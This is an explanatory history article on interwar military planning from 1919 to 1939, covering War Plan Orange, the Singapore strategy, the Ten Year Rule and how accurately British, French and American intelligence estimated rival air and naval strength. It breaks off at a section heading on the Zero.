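# Interwar military planning for future wars, 1919–1939, and how its foresight fared

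## What planners faced in 1919 and how a plan can be judged

Interwar military planning was the work armed forces did, between the peace settlement of 1919 and the German invasion of Poland in September 1939, to prepare for future wars. Staff officers in Washington, London, Paris, Berlin and Tokyo planned campaigns against particular countries, taught methods of fighting with weapons that had been in use for only a few years, and asked governments for ships and aircraft that would take years to build. The Second World War then tested much of this work, so historians can compare many official forecasts with what happened.

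The victors of 1918 wanted to spend their money on things other than arms. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament in August 1919 that the state had to pay its debts and pensions and could hardly cut education, so large savings could come only from armaments. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* quotes the speech. That month the Cabinet told the service departments to assume in their budgets that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force. This instruction, known as the Ten Year Rule, seems to have had little effect on the services before about 1924, but the Cabinet renewed it in 1928 and dropped it only in 1932, after Japanese attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai.

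The United States brought its troops home, stayed out of the League of Nations and in 1922 signed the Washington Treaty, which limited the battleship fleets of the main naval powers. Money became even scarcer in the Depression. In *The Fulcrum of Necessity*, a thesis on American planning before Pearl Harbor, Adolphson (1990) writes that competition for a shrinking defence budget did little to make the Army and Navy cooperate.

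The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and forbade it tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Yet Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the British official history, judges that the peace left Germany potentially stronger than in 1914, because Russia was in revolution and France had spent as much strength as Germany with less prospect of recovering it. French governments saw this and tried to write lasting controls into the settlement, but Britain and the United States blocked the most radical of them. British fear of Germany faded within a few years.

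Gas came into large-scale use in 1915 and tanks in 1916. In *Two Lectures*, talks given to American officers, the military historian Murray (2002) points out that combined-arms tactics, submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had all appeared in early form by November 1918. The only great change of the next war still missing was the parachute assault, and the American airman Billy Mitchell had already proposed one for 1919. Planners could therefore see the direction of change but not how far each weapon would develop or which would matter most, and peacetime gave them few ways to find out. Murray borrows the British historian Michael Howard's comparison to a surgeon who stops operating for twenty or thirty years, reads books and practises on rubber dummies, and then has to operate again.

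### Who did the planning

The United States had no single body that planned for war. The Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers created in 1900, advised the Secretary of the Navy on policy and ship characteristics but could not give orders. A War Plans Division under the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, drafted the plans. The Army had its own War Plans Division from 1921, one of five divisions of the General Staff. It was small, and its first chief had to justify keeping twelve officers.

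After the First World War, the Joint Board had three members each from the Army and the Navy, and a Joint Planning Committee did its work. Its recommendations needed the approval of both service secretaries and sometimes of the President. According to *Early Interservice and International Staff Planning*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the Board was unlikely to reach a conclusion when the two services flatly disagreed. The planners also got little direction from above. Adolphson says a lack of national policy guidance limited their work throughout the period, and no standing committee brought the State Department together with the two services until 1938. Cannon, in *Scylla and Charybdis*, a study of the Army's planning for war with Japan, lists the lack of a unified national security apparatus among the planners' handicaps, along with the weakness of the force they had to plan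 with.

Britain, unlike the United States, had a committee that brought ministers and service chiefs together. The prime minister chaired this Committee of Imperial Defence, which could only advise. Its members, as read out to Parliament in 1926 (Hansard, *Committee of Imperial Defence*), included the foreign secretary, the chancellor of the exchequer, the permanent secretary to the Treasury and the three Chiefs of Staff. The National Archives' *Records of the Committee of Imperial Defence* describes a Chiefs of Staff Committee beneath it that dealt with strategy from 1923, supported by a Joint Planning Committee from 1927. Meeting together led ministers and chiefs to agree, but it did not necessarily help them catch mistakes or produce better plans. Gibbs finds that in the late 1930s they held very similar views on the main lines of strategy, and that the Chiefs substantially supported appeasement.

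In France the Army General Staff drew up the plans, and a council of senior generals, the *Conseil supérieur de la guerre*, advised on major questions of organisation and fortification. The council's vice-president was the general who would command in war. The Treaty of Versailles had abolished the German General Staff, so the German army continued the staff's work in an office called the *Truppenamt*, or Troop Office. Its first head, Hans von Seeckt, soon took command of the army and ordered a large study of the last war.

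Japan divided the work most sharply. Its Army and Navy had separate general staffs, each with its own access to the throne, and the prime minister controlled neither. The Army prepared chiefly to fight Russia and the Navy to fight the United States. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Joint Army and Navy Operations Part I* (1924) missed this weakness. It described the Emperor as commander-in-chief of both services, a cabinet responsible only to him and a highly influential general staff, and judged this arrangement favourable to waging war effectively.

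### Plans, estimates, doctrines and building programmes

These officers produced several kinds of document, and a judgement on one often does not apply to another. A war plan sets out how to fight a named enemy, including the assumptions, objectives, forces and sequence of operations. *The War Plans Division*, also from the US Army's official history, describes American plans as outlines that commanders would follow once the President or the Chief of Staff put them into effect. A mobilization plan is narrower and covers how to raise and train troops at home. Its starting point was the war planners' estimate of how many troops the fighting would need, where and when.

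Most American war plans of the period were color plans, each named for the color that stood for the enemy, such as Orange for Japan, Red for Britain, and Green for Mexico. The Army kept ten or twelve of them current. Staffs believed they should have a plan ready for any conceivable emergency, so the existence of a plan did not mean that anyone expected the war.

An intelligence estimate is a judgement of what forces another country has, what it could do with them and what it probably intends. US Army planners gave such an estimate in December 1921 when they wrote that Japan was the most probable enemy, a statement that *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy* quotes from the files. They and their Navy colleagues based War Plan Orange on that estimate.

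Doctrine is an armed force's agreed teaching on how to fight, set out in manuals and practised in training. A force can develop it without a particular enemy in mind. Murray describes how the US Army Air Corps developed its theory of precision bombing against a generic opponent, using the American economy as its model of the target; the German economy turned out to have quite different weak points.

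A building programme, finally, is a decision to order ships, aircraft, tanks or forts in certain numbers by certain dates. It is the most expensive of these and the slowest to change. A staff can rewrite a plan in a few months, but a battleship takes years to build and then serves for decades, even if the estimate that justified it no longer holds.

### When each power rearmed

Planners seldom got to choose a strategy and then ask for the means. *The War Plans Division* notes that the US Army had to fit its strategy to its resources more often than the reverse. The same was true in most countries until the money came, which happened at very different times.

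| Power | Start of full rearmament | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1933 | Secret preparation and study under the Versailles limits |
| Britain | Spring 1936 | An inquiry into deficiencies from November 1933, then programmes to make them good (Gibbs) |
| France | September 1936 | Heavy spending on frontier fortification, little on new equipment |
| Japan | 1937 | Occupation of Manchuria from 1931; naval limits until the end of 1936 |
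| United States | Navy 1938, air forces September 1939, Army summer 1940 (Murray) | Small forces and tight budgets |

The German army had more than six years of rearmament before fighting a major war. Units of the US Army were in heavy combat in North Africa two years and four months after US rearmament began. An army's poor performance in its first battles may therefore reflect how late it received its first large budget more than poor foresight, and a good performance may owe as much to an early start as to good foresight.

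### Four questions to put to a plan

"Was the plan right?" is too blunt a test for such varied material. The yardstick for the cases that follow is a homemade one, and it has four parts:

1. Did the forecast match events?
2. Did the preparation help even where the forecast was wrong?
3. Did anyone find the error before the war?
4. What did it cost to reverse?

A forecast can be more accurate for some campaigns than for others. Gibbs writes that British pre-war plans were fairly accurate about the early months of war in north-western Europe and some later operations in North Africa. They bore no relation to the German conquest of western Europe or to Japan's advance across South-East Asia.

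A forecast that matches events can also do harm. The Ten Year Rule assumed that Britain would not fight a great war for ten years, and this was correct on every day from August 1919 until September 1929, since Britain next went to war in September 1939. But the rule encouraged the government to put off rebuilding its forces, which takes years, and by 1932 the Chiefs of Staff were complaining of great deficiencies in all three services.

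The color plans show that preparation can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong. Apart from Orange, *The War Plans Division* calls them virtually meaningless as strategy, because they had so little to do with the real alignments of the time. The United States never came near to fighting Britain, but the officers who planned for that war learned how to calculate shipping, troops and timetables. Adolphson considers these trained strategists a more important product of the period than the plans themselves. British air defence is a stronger case, because the benefit was more direct. Jordan, writing in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, traces how it dwindled to almost nothing after 1918 and then grew, through years with no obvious threat, into the most effective system in the world by 1939. In the 1920s British planners measured themselves against the French air force, but much of what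 they built was later useful against Germany.

Errors in a plan do the least harm when they are found in peacetime. When Britain began reviewing its defences in November 1933, it aimed to complete programmes left over from the 1920s, including a scheme for 52 air squadrons. Those programmes had been planned in a more hopeful decade and would be out of date even if completed. Ministers took about twenty months, until July 1935, to admit this and ask for programmes that fitted the actual danger, but that still left four years before the war. American bomber crews had to learn during the war itself. In Murray's account, the doctrine of the Army Air Forces had hardened into dogma, and crews had to learn the same lessons repeatedly, with the loss of many lives. He argues that military leaders will always get part of the future wrong, and that the realistic aim is to be less wrong than the opponent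 and quicker to adapt.

How quickly a force can adapt depends on what it has already bought. Singer's *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years* gives the example of the Gloster Gladiator, a biplane fighter in which the British Air Ministry invested from 1934. New monoplanes such as the Spitfire soon outclassed it, but the ministry still bought more than 700. Singer treats this as a plain case of throwing good money after bad. That is probably too harsh, because dropping a weapon can leave a gap until its replacement is ready. The first Spitfires reached a squadron only in 1938, and an obsolescent fighter was better than none in the meantime.

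### Judging with the ending known

Everyone who applies these questions today knows how the war went, and so is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. According to Murray, this bias enters military history when historians start from a striking event, such as the German breakthrough on the Meuse in May 1940 or the American victory at Midway in 1942, and work backwards to the decisions that led there. They leave out the arguments, accidents and abandoned alternatives. His own verdict, that the American services had by far the most impressive record of any nation given how little money they received, also calls for some caution, because we are most likely to overrate the preparations of the side that won.

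The second difficulty is that crediting a plan with a result means claiming that things would have gone differently without it, and nobody can rerun the war to check. In July 1922 US Navy planners concluded that Japan could take both Guam and the Philippines before the American fleet could reach the western Pacific. Japan took Guam in December 1941 and completed its conquest of the Philippines the following spring, even though the planners had correctly judged what it could do almost twenty years earlier.

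The closest thing to a control group is another country that faced the same problem with much the same evidence. Britain put the first aircraft carriers to sea during the First World War, and the American and Japanese navies knew what it had done. By 1941 both were well ahead of Britain in carrier aviation, and such a difference is harder to attribute to luck or hindsight.

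## Choosing the war to plan for: War Plan Orange and Singapore

After 1919, American planners settled on Japan as the enemy to plan for, partly by elimination. With Germany beaten and Russia in turmoil, only Britain could have fought the United States with any prospect of success, but it could not afford another war and neither public wanted one. Japan was expanding in China, where the United States insisted on equal access to trade. Its troops could also reach the Philippines, an American possession 7,000 miles from the west coast, within days. In *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, Louis Morton, the Army's official historian of Pacific strategy, considers the choice reasonable.

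Cannon describes a yearly cycle in which the intelligence divisions of the two services sent papers to the Joint Planning Committee, which then wrote a new estimate of the situation as the basis for an updated war plan. From 1926 the timetable ran from "M-day", the day general mobilization would begin, so it did not depend on guessing the year of the war.

Under Britain's Ten Year Rule, by contrast, ministers fixed a date without naming an enemy. When the government renewed the rule in 1928, at the urging of Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, it made the ten years restart each day, so the assumed war was always a decade away. This left long projects without a deadline, including the naval base at Singapore, on which British plans against Japan depended.

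### War Plan Red

In War Plan Red, American planners imagined a war with Britain that grew out of commercial rivalry. Most of the US fleet would move to the Atlantic, and the Army would fight to deny Britain bases in the Western Hemisphere from which it could invade. The planners expected a limited war and did not plan to invade Britain itself.

Red-Orange, a war against Britain and Japan together, was a harder problem. Army planners opened their 1923 draft by calling such a coalition unlikely, and the Joint Board never approved a plan for it. But in drafting one, the planners had to consider a war in two oceans with a fleet that could attack in only one. They recommended winning in the Atlantic first, because the stronger enemy was there and the vital areas of the United States were in the northeast. In the Pacific, the country would have to accept humiliating defeats and would probably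 lose its outlying islands.

This is close to the strategy the United States followed from 1941, with Germany in Britain's place. Morton considers the exercise immensely useful for that reason, and the Rainbow plans of 1939 built on it. The planners assumed the wrong enemy coalition, but their reasoning depended much more on the enemies' location and strength than on which countries they were.

### From three months to three years

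By about 1912 naval planners had divided a war with Japan into three phases. First, Japan would overrun the American possessions in the western Pacific. Next, the US fleet would fight its way back across the ocean. Finally, a blockade would cut off Japan's imports until it gave in. For the next quarter of a century planners mostly agreed on the first and third phases but argued about the second.

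Before the First World War, American planners estimated that the fleet would need three or four months to reach the Philippines, and assumed that the garrison could hold out that long. The peace settlement undid this calculation by giving Japan a League of Nations mandate over the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands (except Guam), which lie between Hawaii and the Philippines. The Washington Treaty then barred the United States from improving its defences at Manila and Guam. As early as April 1919, Captain Harry Yarnell, one of the Navy's planners, wrote that the Navy would surely no longer send the fleet to the Philippines when war broke out, and that Japan would eventually capture the islands.

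Leonard Wood, the governor-general of the Philippines and a former Army Chief of Staff, found this intolerable. In February 1923 he wrote to the Secretary of War that abandoning the islands would end in national dishonour. He argued that American ingenuity could solve the problem if the planners were ordered to keep working on it. The next joint estimate, in May 1923, avoided the question of abandonment. The planners reasoned that the Army had to hold Manila Bay because the fleet could not operate near Japan without a large base and the bay was the only suitable place for one, but they did not show that it could be held. Morton leaves open whether Wood's letter caused the change in their position.

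The 1924 plan was close to what naval officers called the through ticket, in which the fleet would sail at once across the Pacific to Manila. The Army was to assemble 50,000 men at Oahu in Hawaii within ten days of the start of the war and have them ready to leave for the Philippines within fourteen. Another 15,000 were to be ready within thirty days to relieve marines in the Marshalls and Carolines and to retake Guam. The Joint Board wanted the garrison to be able to hold Manila Bay for six months.

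The Army did not have these men. It had 118,750 enlisted soldiers in 1924, and Cannon cites a War Department report that put only about 63,000 of them in the continental United States. Some 46,000 of those were busy with training and mobilization, which left about 17,000 for an expedition of 50,000. The Navy's stations in the Philippines could carry out only minor repairs, and the nearest base with even part of what the battle fleet needed was at Pearl Harbor, 5,000 miles away. Morton calls the plan more a statement of hopes than a realistic appraisal.

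### Through ticket or step by step

In *War Plan Orange* (1991), which Cannon describes as the dominant account, Edward Miller calls the officers who wanted to relieve the Philippines immediately "thrusters" and their opponents "cautionaries". The garrison was weak, so the thrusters argued that help would be useful only if it came quickly. In July 1923 the Joint Board had also concluded that retaking the islands would cost far more than defending them in time. The cautionaries replied that a fleet that hurried to Manila would arrive close to Japan's bases with little fuel and nowhere to repair its ships. The British naval writer Hector Bywater had predicted in 1921 that such a fleet would have to fight at a great disadvantage or retreat.

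The planners moved towards the cautious view in stages. In 1926 they dropped the assumption that reinforcements would sail directly to the Philippines and accepted that the fleet would first need bases in the Japanese-held islands. Some then wanted to go further by keeping the main fleet east of Hawaii and relying on economic pressure and raids on Japanese trade. The Joint Board rejected this in January 1928 and ordered a new plan for an offensive.

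Army planners preparing the 1928 plan also estimated that Japan could bring 50,000 to 60,000 men to Luzon, the main Philippine island, within seven days, another 100,000 within fifteen, and 300,000 in all within thirty. In the Philippines, the United States had 11,000 troops, about 6,000 native constabulary, nine bombers and eleven fighters. The planners still gave the garrison the task of holding the entrance to Manila Bay until help came.

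In 1933 Brigadier General Stanley Embick, who commanded the fortress of Corregidor at the mouth of Manila Bay, called sending the fleet early "literally an act of madness". He wrote that Corregidor could probably hold for about a year, but Japanese troops could reach Manila by land and deny the fleet a sheltered harbour. The fleet would have to seize and build up bases on its way west, which would take two or three years. He advised the government to negotiate the neutrality of the Philippines, bring its forces home and defend a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama.

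Army planners in Washington answered that the fleet need not sail at once and that the Navy now favoured an advance through the islands, a view that a war game that year had helped persuade naval officers to adopt. But withdrawal was for the President and Congress to decide, and as long as they meant to keep the Philippines, the planners had to provide for defending them. A 1935 revision made the step-by-step advance official. The fleet would take the Marshalls and then the Carolines, building bases on the way. The Army's own Orange plan of 1936 was the first with no provision for reinforcing the garrison.

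This settled the route, but the services still disagreed about strategy. In late 1937 the Army members of the planning committee wanted to secure the line from Alaska to Panama and decide about an offensive later, while the Navy members insisted on planning to defeat Japan. Lieutenant Colonel Morgan, in *Planning the Defeat of Japan*, a study written in the Army's history office, attributes part of the disagreement to the services' different weapons. A warship fights in much the same way whether attacking or defending, because it shoots while it moves and carries its armour with it. An army unit is much stronger in a fixed position and most vulnerable when it manoeuvres in front of an enemy. Naval officers therefore saw little reason to hold the fleet back, while Army officers thought it very dangerous to send it out before the home defences were ready.

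Embick, by then at the War Department, and Rear Admiral James Richardson spent a month working out a compromise, which became the last version of the plan. Morton (1959) records in *War Plan ORANGE* that both service secretaries had approved it by the end of February 1938.

| | 1924 | 1928 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison's task | Hold Manila Bay | Hold the entrance to the bay first, and the bay area as long as possible | Defend Manila Bay with the forces already there |
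| Reinforcements | 50,000 men ready to leave Hawaii by day 14 | Still planned, with more time to assemble them | None mentioned |
| Fleet | To the western Pacific at the earliest date | Across the Pacific, with more attention to its supply line | Secure Alaska, Hawaii and Panama, then advance through the islands with no deadline |
| Cannon's verdict | Impractical | Marginally better, but rigid | Within the Army's means |

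Cannon goes further and argues that the 1924 and 1928 plans would have led to an early defeat, because the planners put relieving the Philippines ahead of defeating Japan. He considers only whether the US Army could have done what the plans required at the start of a war, without assessing Japanese strength. The troop numbers make his case against the 1924 plan convincing even by this narrow test.

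The later planners did better than their predecessors in some respects, but not on the question of command. In 1924 the Joint Planning Committee wanted a single commander over all Army and Navy forces in the war. The Joint Board ordered the passage removed, and refused again when the committee argued for keeping it. The services were still disputing command in the Pacific in May 1945, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to settle who would control the landings planned for Kyushu, in southern Japan.

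### How Orange compares with the war

The table mainly uses the later form of the plan and grades each item separately. Where versions differed on an important point, it gives both versions.

| Item | What the planners expected | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening attack | A surprise attack, without a declaration of war | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and the Philippines within hours | Right |
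| Philippines | 1924: relief in time. 1938: no provision for relief | No relief came, and Corregidor surrendered in May 1942 | 1924 wrong, 1938 right |
| Island route | Marshalls and Carolines | An advance through the Gilberts, Marshalls and Marianas from November 1943, and another through the Solomons and New Guinea | Half right |
| Decisive battle | A great gun battle between fleets near Asia | Several battles over more than two years, in which aircraft did most of the damage | Wrong |
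| Blockade | Loss of sea trade would wear Japan down | It crippled the Japanese economy | Mostly right |
| Submarines | Mainly support for the battle fleet | A campaign against merchant ships from the first day | Wrong |
| Carriers | Support for the battleships | The fleet's main striking force | Wrong |
| Length | A long war | Three years and eight months of fighting | Right |
| Allies | None on either side | Both sides had them | Wrong |
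| Atomic bomb | Not considered | The United States dropped two in August 1945 | Missed |

The Orange planners expected Japan to strike first, although they are often criticised for not foreseeing it. Morton finds the assumption of a surprise attack in every version of the plan after the Russo-Japanese War, which Japan had begun that way in 1904. In 1936 the planners wrote that the defence of Hawaii would depend almost wholly on not being totally surprised. They also correctly expected a period of strained relations beforehand. This foresight did not save the ships at Pearl Harbor, because the planners expected a surprise attack in general but could not specify a date or place.

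Army planners were less successful in judging why Japan might fight. In 1933 they argued that Japan depended too much on American trade to risk a war. By 1941 the United States had cut off much of that trade, including oil. Morgan says this left Japan desperate to seize supplies by force. He also thinks the Pacific Fleet, meant to deter an attack, invited one because it threatened the flank of any Japanese move south.

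Embick's estimate of two or three years proved accurate. American troops landed on Leyte, in the central Philippines, in October 1944, two years and ten months after Pearl Harbor, though they did not get there quite as the planners had imagined. According to Morgan, naval officers habitually claimed afterward that the war had followed the Central Pacific route of the Orange plan. He objects that the first reinforcements went to the Philippines and to the supply lines from the South Pacific, that the first counteroffensive began in the South Pacific, and that each success there became an argument for sending more forces. His objection is sound for the Army's war, but the fleet did advance through the Marshalls and Marianas, which gave American bombers bases within range of Japan.

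The planners also underestimated the size of the land war. They had expected Orange to be a mainly naval war that would need no large ground armies, although the 1938 plan did provide for an initial Army of 750,000. Morgan considers their underestimate of Army forces, including supply troops and aircraft, one of the main failures of pre-war planning. By the summer of 1945 the Joint Chiefs had ordered an invasion of Kyushu for November, a much larger land operation than the Orange planners had prepared for.

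Whether blockade would have been enough without that invasion is still an open question. Admirals Ernest King and William Leahy believed it would have been. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar inquiry, concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered by November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan to invade. Morgan replies that nobody can show Japan would have surrendered when it did if the Allies had not clearly had the means and the intention to invade. The 1924 planners allowed for this doubt by providing for further action if isolating Japan did not end the war.

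It would be unfair to fault the Orange planners for not foreseeing the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, ten months after the last Orange plan. Even during the war, almost no American planners knew about the weapon.

Carriers and submarines are the strongest evidence against Miller. He judges Orange favourably because the United States broadly carried out its strategy, losing the western Pacific, coming back across the islands and blockading Japan. Critics answer that the planners still thought in terms of a battleship duel and missed the most important changes in technology. Both descriptions are accurate. New weapons changed which ships and aircraft did each job, but the order of the campaign depended on distances, islands and Japan's need for imports, which had not changed since 1912. The Navy had also built long-range submarines to accompany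 the fleet across the Pacific. They could reach Japanese waters and attack merchant ships there, and they eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

The slow version of the plan also left time to correct a mistake about weapons, which the through ticket did not. A battle fleet that set out for Manila in the first weeks would have met Japanese aircraft and torpedoes with whatever it had, while a fleet that took two years could wait for new carriers and learn from its early battles. Miller's praise therefore should not extend to the 1924 plan, but it is fair for the plan as it stood after 1935, with some allowance for how much of it anyone could have worked out from a map.

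### The main fleet to Singapore

Britain had a similar problem and less freedom to solve it. Its alliance with Japan lapsed after the Washington Conference, and it could not pay for one fleet in Europe and another in Asia. In 1921 the government decided to build a naval base at Singapore and keep the main fleet in European waters. If Japan threatened war, the fleet would sail east and operate from the base to protect Malaya, Australia and New Zealand. The Washington Treaty's ban on new Pacific fortifications kept the Americans from building such a base at Manila, but it did not cover Singapore.

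The strategy worked only if the base was ready, the garrison could hold it until the fleet came, and the fleet was free to leave Europe. Successive governments stopped, resumed and slowed construction, and the Ten Year Rule made the delays easier to justify. The great dry dock did not open until 1938. By then Germany and Italy were also likely enemies, and the Admiralty could no longer be sure of sending the main fleet to Singapore.

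British planners dealt with this largely by lengthening the "period before relief", the time for which the garrison would have to hold out. They reckoned it in weeks in the 1920s, but as the danger in Europe grew they extended it, and by the time war began there in September 1939 they were counting in months. The longer estimates were more realistic, but holding out for months required many more troops, aircraft and stores than holding out for weeks, and these did not arrive as fast as the estimates grew. The strategy itself stayed in force. Australia and New Zealand had arranged much of their own defence around the promise of a fleet, so withdrawing it would have done serious political damage. London did not tell them until June 1940, as France collapsed, that it could not send a fleet for the time being.

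The force that reached Singapore on 2 December 1941 was small, built around the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*. Japanese troops began landing in northern Malaya on 8 December, and two days later Japanese aircraft based in Indochina sank both ships. The Japanese army then advanced overland down the peninsula and crossed to the island on 8 February 1942. The garrison surrendered a week later, ten weeks after the first landings.

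Manila Bay and Singapore both fell while their garrisons waited for fleets that did not come. American and British planners had seen the danger years before, but neither government had provided an adequate defence or given up the commitment. American planners, however, had gradually stopped basing their strategy on the relief of Manila, so the United States could lose the Philippines and still begin the long advance they had outlined. British planners had changed the date of the fleet's arrival but had no comparable way to fight Japan if it never arrived. Some of this was beyond their control, since Britain in 1941 was already at war with Germany and Italy and had lost the French navy as an ally, while the United States had two oceans between it and its enemies and a large new fleet under construction.

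## Estimating a rival's strength

The planners of Orange and Singapore needed figures for Japanese ships, aircraft and troops. Much of this information came from attachés, officers posted to embassies to report on foreign armed forces. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American assessments of Japan, describes how easy this work was in the 1920s. The US naval attaché in Tokyo wrote to ask the Japanese Navy Ministry how many aircraft and air stations it had, and the ministry answered. When it told him that the number of reserve airmen was hard to put in figures, he asked for a meeting and learned that there were none.

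Attachés also toured factories and read budgets, newspapers and technical magazines. Japan became more secretive in the 1930s, and after it went to war with China in 1937, foreigners learned very little about its new weapons. Intercepted radio signals filled a few gaps. In 1936 American listeners learned from the rebuilt battleship *Nagato*'s trials that it could reach 25 knots, a knot and a half more than the US Navy had assumed. The General Board then raised the speed it required of new American battleships.

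Industrial data were easier to get, partly because Japan bought most of its machine tools from the United States. In a September 1940 handbook, American intelligence officers estimated how many aircraft Japan could build in an emergency, and added that shortages of tools, materials and skilled workers would end the effort within months. But officers could not tell from such figures what a country intended to do with its forces, and for that they often relied on assumptions.

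### The German air force seen from London

In June 1933 an official of the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché in Berlin, Group Captain Herring, that it was useless to try to keep German air rearmament secret. Herring suspected that the Germans had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react. Purves (1966) reports in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* that the British Air Ministry put the number of German military aircraft at 127 at the beginning of 1933 and 338 by February 1934, including 62 still under construction.

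People outside the Air Ministry produced much larger totals for German air strength by adding airliners that Germany might convert into bombers. The ministry thought about 250 civil aircraft were suitable. Captain Guest, a Member of Parliament, gave figures of 1,099 in March 1934 and 1,800 in July, and Lord Rothermere's newspapers printed figures as high as about 2,400. Purves finds that official estimates were usually closer to the truth than those in Parliament or the press.

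Official British forecasts of German air strength were worse than the counts. In January 1934 the German Air Ministry drew up a programme to build 3,715 aircraft, later raised to 4,021, during 1934 and 1935. British air officers expected slower growth because they assumed that the Germans were too thorough to sacrifice quality for speed, and that Germany wanted only to equal the air forces of the other western powers. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister again, told the Commons that Britain would still have a lead of nearly 50 per cent in Europe a year later. He withdrew the forecast in May 1935, after Hitler had boasted to British ministers that Germany had already caught up. Yet in the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935), the government took Hitler's promise to stop at parity as confirming the basis of its own air plans.

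This underestimate encouraged Britain to rearm for show. According to an official history on ibiblio, the expansion scheme of July 1934 put nearly all its money into front-line squadrons and left only £1.2 million over five years for reserves. Ministers hoped that the announcement alone would deter Germany, but Hitler expanded his own air force faster.

From about 1936 British errors went the other way. The Air Staff prepared for a "knock-out blow", a massive air attack meant to break civilian morale and force a quick surrender. In the spring of 1939 it estimated that Germany had 1,650 long-range bombers and could drop 700 tons of bombs a day for two weeks. *The Opening Phase*, a chapter of the official history of British home defence on ibiblio, compares this estimate with the German figures. For 1938 the table uses a *Sunday Times* estimate, preserved in *Air Strengths* on the New Zealand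 newspaper archive Papers Past, and the totals from Luftwaffe records in the HyperWar Foundation's *First-line Aircraft*.

| Date | Aircraft | British estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1938 | First-line total | 3,200 (press) | 3,307, including 308 transports |
| September 1939 | Long-range bombers | 1,650 (Air Staff, that spring) | 1,180, of which 1,008 were serviceable |
| September 1939 | Reserves | Five times the true number | Fewer than 1,000 |

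The bomber estimate was 40 per cent too high, although a newspaper had come within about 3 per cent of the total for 1938. Some disputes over numbers arose from different definitions. Martin Gilbert, Churchill's biographer, credited him with correctly predicting that Germany would have at least 4,300 first-line aircraft by September 1939. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, replies that the true figure was 2,893, but he counts only serviceable combat aircraft. Including transports and aircraft under repair, the Luftwaffe had 4,131, close to Gilbert's number.

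The more serious mistake was to assume that Germany's bombers were meant for a knock-out blow. The official historian found no evidence that the German High Command had approved even a provisional plan for one when war began. In September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, whom the Luftwaffe had asked to study a war with Britain, reported that it could not win such a war from its existing bases.

*The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark, 2010) argues that faulty intelligence was crucial in shaping appeasement. According to a history of the Luftwaffe on ibiblio, German intelligence officers in 1939 attributed the Munich agreement partly to panic in London and Paris about air attack, and suggested that a war in eastern Europe might therefore remain local. So the British overestimate may have misled Germany as well. But fear of bombing was only one reason for Munich, and ministers who already wanted to avoid war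 had little incentive to question frightening figures. The fear also helped to justify spending on radar and fighters, which Britain needed in 1940.

### French estimates

French intelligence obtained details of the German aircraft programme of 1934, probably from someone inside the German Air Ministry, and shared some of what it knew with the British. But when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the French General Staff estimated that Germany had nearly 300,000 men there, because it counted Nazi party formations and other auxiliaries as soldiers. The real force was fewer than 40,000 soldiers and armed police. General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, told the government that the army could not expel them without a large mobilization, and France did not act.

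In August 1938 the Luftwaffe invited General Joseph Vuillemin, chief of the French air force, to Germany and put on an impressive display. He came home convinced that French aircraft would last about two weeks in a war. He had good reason to be pessimistic, since French squadrons were flying obsolete planes, but he had seen what the Germans chose to show him.

### What American observers noticed and missed

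*A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) reviews Thomas Mahnken's comparison of American intelligence on Japan, Germany and Britain. In Germany, capable American attachés on good terms with German officers learned some closely guarded secrets, but they never properly understood German air doctrine and learned little about missiles. American observations of British and German armoured forces influenced the doctrine and organisation of the United States' own. In Japan, the Americans missed most of the important innovations because of Japanese secrecy and their own mistaken preconceptions, but they watched Japanese landings in China and used what they saw in designing landing craft.

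Mahnken gives three reasons why some innovations were easier to notice than others:

- Intelligence services watched established weapons more readily than they searched for new ones.
- They recognised small improvements to weapons that had proved themselves in war more easily than technology and doctrine without a combat record.
- They found it easier to see what their own forces were already exploring than what those forces had ignored or rejected.

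These reasons fit German missiles well but do not explain the Zero, because single-seat fighters were familiar weapons that every major air force was trying to improve.

### The Type 93 torpedo

The Japanese navy's Type 93 torpedo, which the fleet received in 1935, burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of compressed air. This gave it a range of up to 40 kilometres on its slower settings and left almost no wake. It was 24 inches in diameter, while American destroyers used 21-inch torpedoes.

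In March 1937 the US naval attaché and his assistant visited Japan's main torpedo school and asked directly about larger torpedoes and types that left no track. The visitors believed their hosts, who denied experimenting with oxygen, said a bigger torpedo would be too cumbersome for a destroyer, and hurried them to see a 21-inch one.

The Tides of History (2019) recounts how the attaché Henri Smith-Hutton found a better source at a Tokyo tennis club, a man of Chinese and Japanese descent whose school was about to visit a destroyer. Smith-Hutton taught him to judge a torpedo's diameter by eye. The man came back with an estimate of up to 25 inches and said a Japanese sailor had boasted that the torpedoes ran on oxygen alone. Smith-Hutton reported this to the Office of Naval Intelligence on 22 April 1940 and received no reply.

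The office passed the report on. According to the Navy historian Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the Bureau of Ordnance thought compressed oxygen too dangerous to use and did not believe that Japan could have built a better torpedo than the American one, so it dismissed the report. Naval intelligence did not accept that the larger torpedo existed until April 1943. By then American ships had fought several night battles off Guadalcanal, often holding a steady course while they fired their guns because their captains thought they were out of torpedo range.

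American officers had also undercounted the torpedoes on Japanese warships. As late as October 1942 they thought the *Takao*-class cruisers carried eight torpedo tubes instead of sixteen, and they overlooked the spare torpedoes on most Japanese cruisers and destroyers. Pyke calculates that these ships could fire more than twice as many torpedoes in a battle as the Americans estimated.

### The Zero

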